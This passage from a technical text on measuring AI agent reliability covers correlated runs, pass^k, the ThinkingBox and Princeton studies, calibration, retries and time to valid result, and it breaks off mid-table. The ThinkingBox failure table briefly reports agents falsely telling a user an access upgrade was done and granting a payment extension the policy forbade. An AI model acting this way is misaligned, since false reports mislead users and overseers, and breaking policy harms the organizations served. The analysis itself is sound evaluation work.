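The formulas so far assume that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 40 of a benchmark's 50 tasks and always fails on the other 10. Running each task 20 times gives 1,000 runs but only 50 independent observations, because every run after the first repeats the same result.

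Most agents are less predictable than that. The within-task correlation, *ρ*, measures how strongly runs of the same task tend to agree. It is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks:

*ρ* = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

It is 1 in the example above, and 0 if every task is equally hard for the agent. With *M* tasks and *K* runs of each, the *MK* runs carry as much information about the agent's general success rate as

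*MK* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

independent runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance behind this formula by looking at pairs of runs. Runs of two different tasks are unrelated, so their errors tend to cancel out. Runs of the same task share its difficulty, so their errors partly add up, and the number of such pairs grows with almost the square of *K*.

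Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks 20 times each, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.6. The 1,000 runs then give about as much information as 81 independent runs, since 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.6) is about 81. If the agent's success rate is 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. An evaluator who treated all 1,000 runs as independent would report a margin of about 2.5 points.

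Adding tasks helps much more than adding runs:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 81 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 82 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 156 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 294 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Mustahsan and colleagues measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, although the models they used (GPT-4o and GPT-5) are now old. They recommend spending a fixed budget on more tasks before more runs. But their formula for the standard error divides by the total number of runs, as if all runs were independent. In the example with 50 tasks, that formula would give a standard error 3.5 times too small.

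*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### The same tasks or new ones?

The correct margin of error depends on whether the evaluator wants to know the agent's success rate on the tested tasks, which NIST, the US standards institute, calls "benchmark accuracy", or on tasks of that kind in general, which it calls "generalized accuracy". If a laboratory will only ever run the same 50 pipelines, their difficulty is fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs. The laboratory can make that uncertainty as small as it likes by doing more runs.

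*Contain, Conform, Compare*, a 2026 evaluation of small coding agents, ran an unchanged agent on 128 tasks in two sessions, with four runs of each task per session. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 in the second. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and was inconsistent on only 35.

For one session of 512 runs, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.75 points. If the same tasks are run again, the standard error is only 1.0 point, because the agent's results on most of them hardly vary. Only 34% of the variance was within tasks, which implies a correlation of about 0.66 between runs of the same task. For a new set of 128 tasks of the same kind, the standard error is therefore about 3 points.

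Sochat and Milroy's experiment had only one variant-calling task, so its interval of 65% to 95% applies to further runs of that task. More repeats could not show how the agent would do with different data.

Adding tasks to a benchmark helps only if they resemble the ones the agent will meet in practice. A benchmark of tutorial examples could give a very precise estimate of an agent's success rate on tutorials, but that rate might not hold for other work.

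### Resampling by task

An evaluator can calculate the margin of error for new tasks without estimating the correlation. The method is a form of the bootstrap, which uses random draws from the data to imitate repeating the whole experiment. With 50 tasks and 20 runs of each, it works like this:

1. Draw 50 tasks at random from the 50, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear several times and others not at all.
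2. Take all 20 runs of every drawn task and calculate the overall success rate.
3. Do this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the success rates form the interval.

Drawing whole tasks rather than individual runs is essential. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, a 2026 paper on agent memory, draws whole tasks because the attempts at a task share its goal, tools and environment. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, instead averages the runs of each task and treats those averages as the data, so 146 tasks with three runs each count as 146 observations. This simpler method gives nearly the same answer when there are many tasks.

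Tasks sometimes come in groups. For example, ten variant-calling tasks that use the same DNA reads will tend to succeed or fail together, so the evaluator should draw all ten as a unit. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

Resampling is unreliable when there are few tasks. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from small samples were too narrow, and they have zero width if every run succeeds. For small benchmarks with grouped data, the only method they tested that worked well was a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend a related approach in NIST's report AI 800-3. Their mixed models also estimate how hard each task is and how much of the variance comes from each source,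 which helps the evaluator decide whether to add tasks or runs. But the evaluator has to choose a suitable statistical model and check that it fits.

### Comparing two agents

Telling two good agents apart takes more data than most people expect. Suppose one agent's true success rate is 80% and the other's is 85%. An evaluator usually wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of finding one when the agents are equal (its level). The number of independent runs needed for each agent is

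*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Telling a success rate of 80% from one of 85% takes 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275)/0.0025, or about 900, independent runs per agent. Telling 80% from 90% takes only about 200, because doubling the difference cuts the number to roughly a quarter. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, with a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same task, even unlimited runs are equivalent to only 83 independent ones, so this kind of comparison could never reach 900.

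The evaluator can reduce the number of tasks needed by giving both agents the same tasks and comparing their results task by task. Hard tasks tend to lower both agents' scores, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels out. Suppose the agents have success rates of 80% and 85%, and each runs every task once. If their results were unrelated, exactly one agent would succeed on 29% of tasks (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85). If this happens on only 15% of tasks, the evaluator needs about 460 tasks instead of 900.

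McNemar's test is a simple way to compare two agents that attempted the same tasks. It uses only the tasks on which exactly one agent succeeded, and calculates how often coin tosses would split them at least as unevenly between the two agents. Suppose that, out of 50 tasks, 3 are solved only by the first agent and 9 only by the second. The second agent leads by 12 percentage points, but coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time.

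Repeated runs help more when comparing two agents on the same tasks than when estimating a single success rate. Pairing the results by task removes much of the variance between tasks, so a larger share of the remaining variance is between runs, which averaging reduces. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 percentage points to 7.5.

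The number of runs needed depends on the agent. In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration, and 46% came from differences between configurations, even after they excluded runs that did no better than a trivial answer. Averaging five runs raises the share due to configuration to about 81%, and they conclude that about five runs are needed to compare configurations reliably.

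Many published improvements are small compared with this noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run of each task they counted. They warn that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance. In the agent-memory paper, an unchanged agent had the same success rate in two tests on the same customer-service tasks, three days apart, but the 95% interval for the difference was −7.0 to +7.3 points.

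Setting the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero does not eliminate noise; Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the behavior the evaluator is trying to measure.

When an evaluator compares many agents, some pairs can appear different by chance alone. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific tasks with five runs each, compared 11 agent configurations in all 55 possible pairs and found a clear difference in 45. If all 11 had been equally good, about three pairs would still have appeared different at the 5% level, far fewer than 45. An evaluator who cares about one particular comparison should name it before seeing the results. An evaluator who wants to search all 55 can divide the 5% level by 55, and so accept a difference only if chance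 would produce it less than about 0.1% of the time.

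## Does the agent succeed when the task is repeated?

Two agents can both succeed 50% of the time over many runs but differ in how consistently they succeed on a given task. Suppose a laboratory has ten pipeline tasks. One agent has an even chance of success each time it tries any of them, while the other always succeeds on the same five and always fails on the rest. Only the second agent is useful unattended, because once the staff know which five tasks it can do, they can give it those and do the others themselves.

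Two measures separate these agents. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* runs succeed, again averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds on a particular task with probability *p*, and its runs are independent, then all *k* runs succeed with probability *p*ᵏ and all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. So

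pass^k = the average over tasks of *p*ᵏ

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For two runs, the results are:

| Agent | Average success rate | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic (*p* = 0.5 on every task) | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Steady (*p* = 1 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Raising the average success rate to the power *k* gives the lowest value that pass^k could have, so it can't replace the task-by-task calculation. It gives 0.5² = 25% for both agents, which is right for the erratic agent but half the true figure for the steady one. For two attempts, the true figure is the average of *p*², which equals the square of the average *p* plus the variance of *p* between tasks, and the shortcut leaves out the variance. The highest possible value of pass^k is the average success rate itself, which an agent reaches if its result on each task never varies.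 For an agent that averages 95%, pass^20 could be anywhere from 36% to 95%.

If a laboratory sends the agent 20 different tasks, drawn at random from a large pool, the probability that all 20 succeed is the average success rate raised to the power 20. A laboratory that runs the same pipeline every week needs pass^k instead, because it is repeating one task.

### Estimating both measures from the same runs

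An evaluator never sees *p*, only *c* successes in *n* runs of each task. To estimate pass^k, imagine drawing *k* of the *n* runs at random. There are C(*n*,*k*) possible draws, where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, and C(*c*,*k*) of them contain only successes. Another C(*n*−*c*,*k*) contain only failures. For each task, then,

pass^k ≈ C(*c*,*k*) / C(*n*,*k*)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n*−*c*,*k*) / C(*n*,*k*)

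and the evaluator averages these over the tasks. With 3 successes in 5 runs there are 10 possible pairs, of which 3 are two successes and 1 is two failures. The estimate of pass^2 is 30% and that of pass@2 is 90%.

These estimators are right on average because any *k* different runs are independent attempts, so the chance that they all succeed is exactly *p*ᵏ. A simpler estimator, the observed success rate raised to the power *k*, gives (3/5)² = 36% in the same example. It is too high on average because it amounts to drawing runs with replacement, which allows the same successful run to be counted more than once.

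The error is small for *k* = 2 but grows as *k* approaches *n*. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 95%, its true pass^20 is 36%. Over many experiments of 20 runs each, the exact estimator averages 36% and the simpler one 52%.

When *k* equals *n*, the exact estimator gives each task either 1 or 0, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs scores 0. For a finer measure, an evaluator can do more runs with the same *k* or report a smaller *k*, such as pass^5 from 20 runs.

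### ThinkingBox

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) present a test environment called ThinkingBox and use it to test 18 models on the same 507 business workflows. Each model ran every workflow 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. The workflows belong to five fictional organizations: an online shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consultancy. They follow the structure of real support cases, with invented names and records. None of them is a data pipeline, but the problem is similar because the agent must choose from between 27 and 38 components, follow a written policy, and complete several steps that depend on the results of earlier ones.

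A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the customer or employee and gives details only when the agent asks. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest wants a quiet room. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, record the preference on the booking and close the support ticket with the correct resolution.

As in Agent-Diff, every run starts from a fresh copy of the records and fails if any entry is wrong, missing or extra at the end. On 30 of the tasks, a model judge also checks the final reply, for example to see whether the agent warned the guest that a quiet room depends on availability.

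This table shows five of the models. The last column is the share of tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded.

| Model | Single-run success rate | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

Among real models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about the closest to the steady and erratic agents, respectively. Their single-run rates differ by about one point, well within the margin of error. But Opus 5 solved 241 tasks every time, never solved 106, and was inconsistent on the other 160, while GPT-5.4 solved 128 every time, never solved 45, and was inconsistent on 334. Raising Opus 5's single-run rate to the power 20 would have predicted a pass^20 of 0.03%. GPT-6 Astra ranked only fifth on single runs but second on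 repeated success.

Li and colleagues report pass^20 figures that are higher than the exact values for most models, including 10.9% for Qwen3.8-27B and 30.6% for GPT-5.4, because they raised each task's observed success rate to the power 20. They chose this estimator because the exact one is zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes and so barely separates the weaker models. That concern is reasonable, but their estimator overstates repeatability. Qwen3.8-27B passed all 20 runs on only 38 tasks. Their figure for Opus 5 equals its exact value, so the comparison slightly favors the other models. Microsoft reports the exact value for GPT-5.4, 25.25%.

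Two features of the test make repeated success harder than it might be in other tests. Li and colleagues count system errors as failures, which is fair to users but severe over 20 runs. If outages spoiled 1% of an otherwise perfect agent's runs, its pass^20 would be 82%. The simulated customer also phrases its replies differently in each run.

The simulated customer sometimes gets its own facts wrong. Two model judges flagged 6.3% of 19,390 customer messages as inventing or contradicting something important, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. The judges flagged 10.4% of messages to GPT-5.4 and 1.7% of those to Opus 5, so the customer's errors may account for some of the difference between the two models.

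### How the ThinkingBox runs failed

Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs of 14 models into four kinds. The shares are averages over the models.

| Kind of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not recover from a tool error or failed lookup | 79.9% | The system refused to upgrade an employee's access because he already had a lower level. The agent told him the upgrade was done. |
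| The agent made a wrong change | 10.3% | The agent saw that a customer had already used the two payment extensions allowed in a year, and granted a third. |
| The agent left the request unresolved | 7.0% | The agent marked a ticket as solved while the parcel was still missing, and stopped mid-sentence. |
| The agent made no change | 2.9% | The agent found a missing-parcel ticket and reported its status, but did not put it on hold as the policy required. |

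The 79.9% figure partly reflects how the runs were labelled. Each run gets one label, and the rules check for an unrecovered tool error first, so a run with both a tool error and a wrong change counts only as a tool error. Even so, wrong changes made up 30% of failures in the car insurance tasks, which depend heavily on limits and eligibility rules.

### Repeating, rewording and breaking things

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton studied repeatability in more detail, testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent ran the 165 questions of GAIA and the 26 valid airline tasks of τ-bench five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, so they may have overestimated how consistent agents are in ordinary use.

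They compare the five runs of a task in several ways, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Outcome.** If the agent succeeds in a share *s* of the runs, the score is (2*s* − 1)². It is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed.
- **Choice of actions.** This score compares how often each type of action occurs in each pair of runs, ignoring the order.
- **Order of actions.** This score counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, and divides by the length of the longer one.
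- **Resources.** For cost, time and number of calls, they divide the standard deviation by the mean. If the average of these ratios is *v*, the score is e^(−*v*), so a typical variation of 50% gives 0.61.

Suppose one run checks the reads, prepares the reference, aligns, sorts and calls variants, and another swaps the first two steps. Both runs take the same five actions, so the choice of actions scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions, so the order scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

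The outcome score is biased upward with so few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly. A 3–2 split scores 0.04, a 4–1 split scores 0.36, and five identical outcomes score 1, so the agent's average score is 0.2. With *K* runs, the average is 1/*K*. For five runs, an evaluator can remove this bias by calculating 1 − 1.25 × (1 − score), which turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.6 into 0.5.

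Rabanser and colleagues found only modest outcome consistency in every model, with no reliable improvement in the newest ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Their resource use varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The study's summary, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. It may also be partly because small models fail more often, since an agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score.

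In the next test, GPT-4o reworded each instruction in five ways that imitated hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The robustness score is the accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 60% to 51%, the score is 0.85. Rewording barely changed the accuracy of most leading models on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request leads to much the same few actions however the customer words it, whereas a slightly different reading of a research question can start a completely different search.

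Rewording can also change the task by accident. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital.

They also injected faults into 20% of tool calls, mostly timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections. Most agents scored close to 1, and they did about as well when field names and date formats changed. But the fault test was milder than 20% implies. According to the published procedure, the software that injects a fault first retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reach the agent, which is about 2% of its calls. A run with ten calls has an 81% chance of showing the agent no faults.

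This helps to explain why the Princeton agents seemed to cope well with faults, while most ThinkingBox failures involved a tool error. A timeout goes away if the agent tries again, but an error like "Employee already has access" persists because the agent's plan is wrong and it needs a different one.

The study's best-known conclusion is that two years of rising accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability. The overall score somewhat understates these gains. A third of it is robustness, and two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum. Another third is consistency, and a model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time scores lower on outcome consistency. The finding that agents often fail on tasks they have solved before does not depend on the overall score, and ThinkingBox confirms it with newer models and more runs.

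### Does the agent know when it has failed?

An inconsistent agent would be easier to live with if it could tell which of its results were wrong. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then measured two properties:

- **Calibration** is good if the agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure it, they group runs by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate.
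- **Discrimination** is good if the agent is more confident in its successes than in its failures. The score is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, so guessing gives 0.5.

An agent can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which results to check. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to distinguish successes from failures. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures scores 0.97.

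Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. But all the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination improved in newer models on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and in some recent models it got worse.

Accepting only the most confident results raised the success rate modestly for most models on GAIA. On τ-bench it was no better than accepting results at random, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. A laboratory that reviewed only the results its agent rated with low confidence would therefore miss many of the bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues used the agents' own confidence ratings because anyone can ask for them through an ordinary interface. A separate model that reads the whole record of a run might detect bad results better, but they did not test one.

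### Is repeatability worth measuring separately?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that raising an agent's success rate is not enough to make it reliable unless the agent always succeeds. Agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and harder benchmarks keep appearing. Two agents with the same accuracy can also differ in whether anyone can predict their failures.

When an agent's average success rate is close enough to 100%, it nearly determines pass^k. With an average of 99.9%, pass^20 must be at least 98%, and with 99% it must be between 82% and 99%. With 95%, pass^20 can be anywhere from 36% to 95%.

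Li and colleagues also tested several models on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming exercises. The gap there was much smaller, as expected from the objection. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 93.9% of single runs and solved 88.4% of the exercises in all five runs. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly lower single-run rate (93.3%) but solved more exercises in all five runs (92.7%).

Another objection is that variety can be good. A brainstorming assistant should not produce the same ideas every day, and an agent that can take several routes may get around an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users leave out any measure that conflicts with their goals, or use it only for diagnosis. For software pipelines, this suggests requiring consistent outcomes and using the consistency of the agent's paths only to help diagnose problems.

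In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six older models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools always gave the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sequence of tools the agent called had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, while the arguments it passed to them had a similarity of 0.69. When two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two tool calls 60% of the time. The arguments were less similar for vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?" (0.52), than for clear ones (0.72).

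Yagubyan then split the combinations of model and task in half by how similar their tool sequences were. The half with more similar sequences was correct 90.2% of the time, and the other half 61.2%. Variation in the tools' arguments did not predict failure.

The link between similar tool sequences and correctness comes partly from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if the agent had called all the required tools, so a missing tool lowered both similarity and correctness. Harder tasks may also have made agents both less consistent and less accurate. The finding that varied arguments are harmless probably does not apply to scientific pipelines. In the office tasks, the arguments that varied were details such as search wording or email text. In variant calling, the ploidy setting is also an argument, and an agent that alternated between 1 and 2 would call the same tools in the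 same order but produce inconsistent results.

### When is it fair to retry?

Retrying can help an agent with tasks it solves some of the time, but not with tasks it never solves. The potential gain, as measured by pass@k, depends on the agent. With 20 attempts at each ThinkingBox task, Kimi-K3 would complete 93.9% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 only 79.1%, although Opus 5 is clearly better when each has one attempt.

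But pass@k assumes that somebody can recognize the successful attempt, and a working laboratory doesn't have the answer key that a benchmark uses for this. In 81% of the 79,853 failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent had changed something in the database and then finished normally, so a person watching for crashes or unfinished work would have seen no reason to retry.

Suppose an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, and retries until a check accepts the result. If the check accepts every good result and a share *a* of bad ones, the final result is right with probability

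*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *a*)

For the erratic agent, with *p* = 0.5, a perfect check raises the success rate from 50% to 100%, while a check that misses 81% of failures raises it only to 55%.

ThinkingBox also restores the database before each run, which seldom happens in real use. Without that reset, the insurance agent's second attempt would have started with the third payment extension already granted.

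A retry is therefore a legitimate part of the agent's work if

- something other than the answer key can detect the failure,
- the failed attempt changed nothing, or the harness can undo the changes,
- the evaluator set the maximum number of attempts in advance, and
- the time and cost of the run include every attempt.

Data pipelines often meet these conditions because the agent can work on a copy of the data. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system that writes the code for each stage and tests it in a sandbox on 10 rows, then 100, then 1,000, before using the full data. If the code fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to three times by default. The system also checks for problems that don't raise an error, such as a stage that loses most of the rows or produces the wrong columns. A similar check in a genomics pipeline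 could compare chromosome lengths between files to catch mismatched reference genomes.

Even with these retries, only 78% of tasks had the same outcome every time Khurana's system repeated them, although the overall pass rate stayed within 4 percentage points from one repetition to the next. An evaluator should treat an agent and its retries as a single system and measure how often it succeeds repeatedly. For example, with a perfect check and up to three attempts, the erratic agent would succeed on 87.5% of tasks (1 − 0.5³), but twice in a row on only 77%.

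## How long does a valid result take?

Retries can raise an agent's success rate, but every extra attempt takes time. The *time to valid result* is the time from when the agent receives the task until somebody has a result that passes the checker. It can be much longer than the time the agent takes to produce an output, because the output may be wrong.

### Building a pipeline and running it

Younesi, Najafabadi Samani and Fahringer (2025), in *AutoStreamPipe*, report building time separately from the speed of the finished pipeline. Their system turns a written request into a pipeline for a continuous stream of data, such as one that counts the words in incoming messages every 30 seconds. They compare it with manual coding and with NiFi, a visual tool for connecting components on screen. These are the results for their complex pipelines:

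| | AutoStreamPipe | NiFi | Manual coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building time | 25–45 minutes | 45–70 minutes | 150–300 minutes |
| Events processed per second | 72,000 | 60,000 | 78,000 |
| Longest delay for 99% of events | 55.7 ms | 84.7 ms | 54.4 ms |

The generated pipelines took far less time to build than the handwritten ones but processed about 8% fewer events per second, so which is faster overall depends on the amount of data. At the midpoints of the two ranges, building takes 35 minutes instead of 225, which saves 190 minutes. If both pipelines then process the same backlog, the handwritten one finishes first only if it needs more than 38 hours to do so. Building time therefore matters more to someone who needs one answer today, and processing speed matters more to a company that will run the pipeline for years.

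Running speed also depends on which components the agent picks. *AutoLLMCompose* (2026), a master's thesis, compares four ways of choosing among web services. The best way was to check first that a service could do the job, then compare response time, throughput and availability.

The building times in AutoStreamPipe are out of date because its models date from 2024, and they may not measure the time to a valid result. Younesi and colleagues score each pipeline from 0 to 1 by its errors. A pipeline with one syntax error, one logical error and one runtime error scores 0.5, and their complex pipelines averaged 0.59. A note beside the speed figures suggests that the researchers measured speed after dealing with the errors. If the building times leave out those repairs, they understate the time to a valid result.

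### Where the building time goes

An agent that builds a pipeline spends time on model calls, running components, queues and waiting for outside events, and retries add to each. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed the coding agent Claude Code on 144 programming tasks, using two models. Model calls took 40–45% of the time, tools 13–24%, and starting the container and the agent 31–48%. Most of the startup time went to preparing large container images, so another harness could have a very different split.

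Zheng and colleagues also looked for retries, which they defined as three or more consecutive commands running the same test. Retries took 7% of the total time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 20% with GLM-4.7-Flash, which once repeated a test 56 times in a row. Retry time overlaps with model and tool time, so an evaluator should label it within those categories rather than add it to them.

Other kinds of agent spend even less of their time on model calls. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten applications and found that tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model in five of them. An agent that does machine-learning research spent 90% of its time running experiments. Genomics pipelines can be similar, because aligning the reads from a whole human genome can take hours.

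A faster model shortens only the time spent on model calls. If those calls take 40% of the total time, a model that is twice as fast reduces the total by 20%. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) likewise reports that neither a faster model nor more processing power always speeds up an agent.

Queues can make the same agent look fast one day and slow the next. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) monitored commercial model services for a week and found that call times varied up to 69-fold, even with the same question and answer length. Agents running on the same machine can also slow each other down. In *You Name It, I Run It*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) describe an agent that installs software projects and runs their tests. It took 74 minutes per project on average, but they ran five projects at once on one machine, which may have lengthened that time. An evaluator who compares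 two agents should alternate their runs on the same machine, so that busy periods affect both equally.

Sometimes an agent has to wait for something it can't speed up, such as a job on a shared computing cluster. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, by Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, tests agents on 100 tasks that involve waiting, such as watching a music feed and liking a song when it appears. The total time depends mainly on when the event happens, so the delay between the event and the agent's response is a better measure of the agent's speed.

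How the agent waits strongly affects cost. With GPT-5.4, the median task cost $1.17 when the agent paused for a fixed time before checking the page again, and $0.23 when a small program monitored the page and called the model only after a change. When the researchers lengthened the tasks from 10 minutes to 40, the medians were $4.65 and $0.48, and the cheaper method also completed more tasks (69 versus 56).

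### Counting every run

Suppose an agent attempts one variant-calling task ten times, with a limit of 60 minutes per run. Seven runs give a valid result, after 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 30 minutes. One gives a wrong result after 3 minutes, and two are still running at the limit.

Successful runs take a median of 6 minutes and a mean of 9.4 minutes. Both figures exclude failed runs, but a user can't know in advance which runs will fail. An agent can also improve these figures by succeeding less often. With a 10-minute limit, the 30-minute run would fail and the mean for successful runs would drop to 6 minutes.

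Failed runs often cost the most. Bouzenia and Pradel's agent ran the tests of 33 out of 50 projects. Model calls cost an average of $0.10 for the projects that succeeded and $0.34 for those that failed, because the agent kept trying until its budget ran out. Dividing the cost of all 50 projects by the 33 successes gives about $0.24 per success, more than twice the average for successful runs. The agent took an average of 74 minutes per project, which is 112 minutes per success by the same calculation.

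A better way to present the ten runs is to plot the share of *all* runs that have a valid result by each time. The curve is a staircase that rises whenever a run succeeds. This table gives its height, along with the other runs:

| Minutes since the start | Valid result | Wrong result | No result yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 7 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
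| 30 | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 60 | 70% | 10% | 20% |

Half of all runs have a valid result by 7 minutes and six in ten do by 10 minutes, but only seven in ten do by 60 minutes. The curve of this share over time also shows whether the choice between two agents depends on the deadline, because one agent may be ahead at 10 minutes and the other at 60.

If one number is needed, the evaluator can average the time to a valid result over all runs, counting the full time limit for any run that never produced one. For the ten runs, this *restricted mean* is (66 + 3 × 60)/10 = 24.6 minutes. The quick wrong answer counts as 60 minutes. Because the mean depends on the limit, two agents should be compared under the same limit.

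### Stopped runs and wrong runs

The wrong run and the two stopped runs all count as failures in the success rate. The stopped runs might have become valid after 61 minutes or after three hours, but the wrong run had already ended. With no time limit, the success rate could therefore be anything from 70% to 90%.

Statisticians call the stopped runs *censored*, because the evaluator knows only that they would have taken more than 60 minutes. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics for such data. Medical researchers use it because some patients are still alive when a study ends. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to the number of steps an agent takes before ending an episode, and treats episodes that reach the 20-step limit as censored.

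The most common method, the Kaplan–Meier curve, assumes that censored runs would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as the others. This is wrong for a run that has already ended with a bad result. If the evaluator marks the 3-minute run as censored, the method drops it from the count and the curve rises to 7/9 (78%) instead of 70%. The error would be much larger for an agent that gave a wrong answer after one minute in half its runs and a right answer after five minutes in the rest. If the wrong answers were marked as censored, the curve would reach 100% instead of 50%.

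The right method treats valid and wrong results as *competing outcomes*, because a run that ends in one can't end in the other. Whenever a run succeeds, the curve rises by

(share of runs still going) × (new valid results / runs still under observation)

When every run has the same time limit and nothing else interrupts it, this formula gives the same answer as simple counting. It is useful when runs stop at different times. Suppose a power cut had ended an eleventh run after 6.5 minutes. Just before minute 7, an estimated 6/11 of the runs are still going, but the evaluator can observe only five of them. One of these succeeds at minute 7, so the curve rises by 6/11 × 1/5, or 10.9 points. By 30 minutes it reaches 69%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would give 64%, and leaving it out would give 70%.

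This works only if the interruption had nothing to do with how the run was going. If a person stops runs that look stuck, those runs had worse prospects than the others, and the curve will be too high.

### How long would it take with retries?

Suppose somebody recognizes every failure and starts the task again until a run succeeds. If an attempt takes *m* minutes on average and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected total time *E* is one attempt plus, with probability 1 − *p*, another *E*. So *E* = *m* + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives

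*E* = *m* / *p*

This is the same as dividing the total time of all the runs by the number of successes. The ten runs took 189 minutes in total (66 for the seven successes, 3 for the wrong result and 120 for the two stopped runs), so a valid result takes 189/7 = 27 minutes on average.

A shorter limit reduces the time lost on runs that are going nowhere:

| Limit | Total time of the ten runs | Valid results | Expected time with retries |
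|---|---|---|---|
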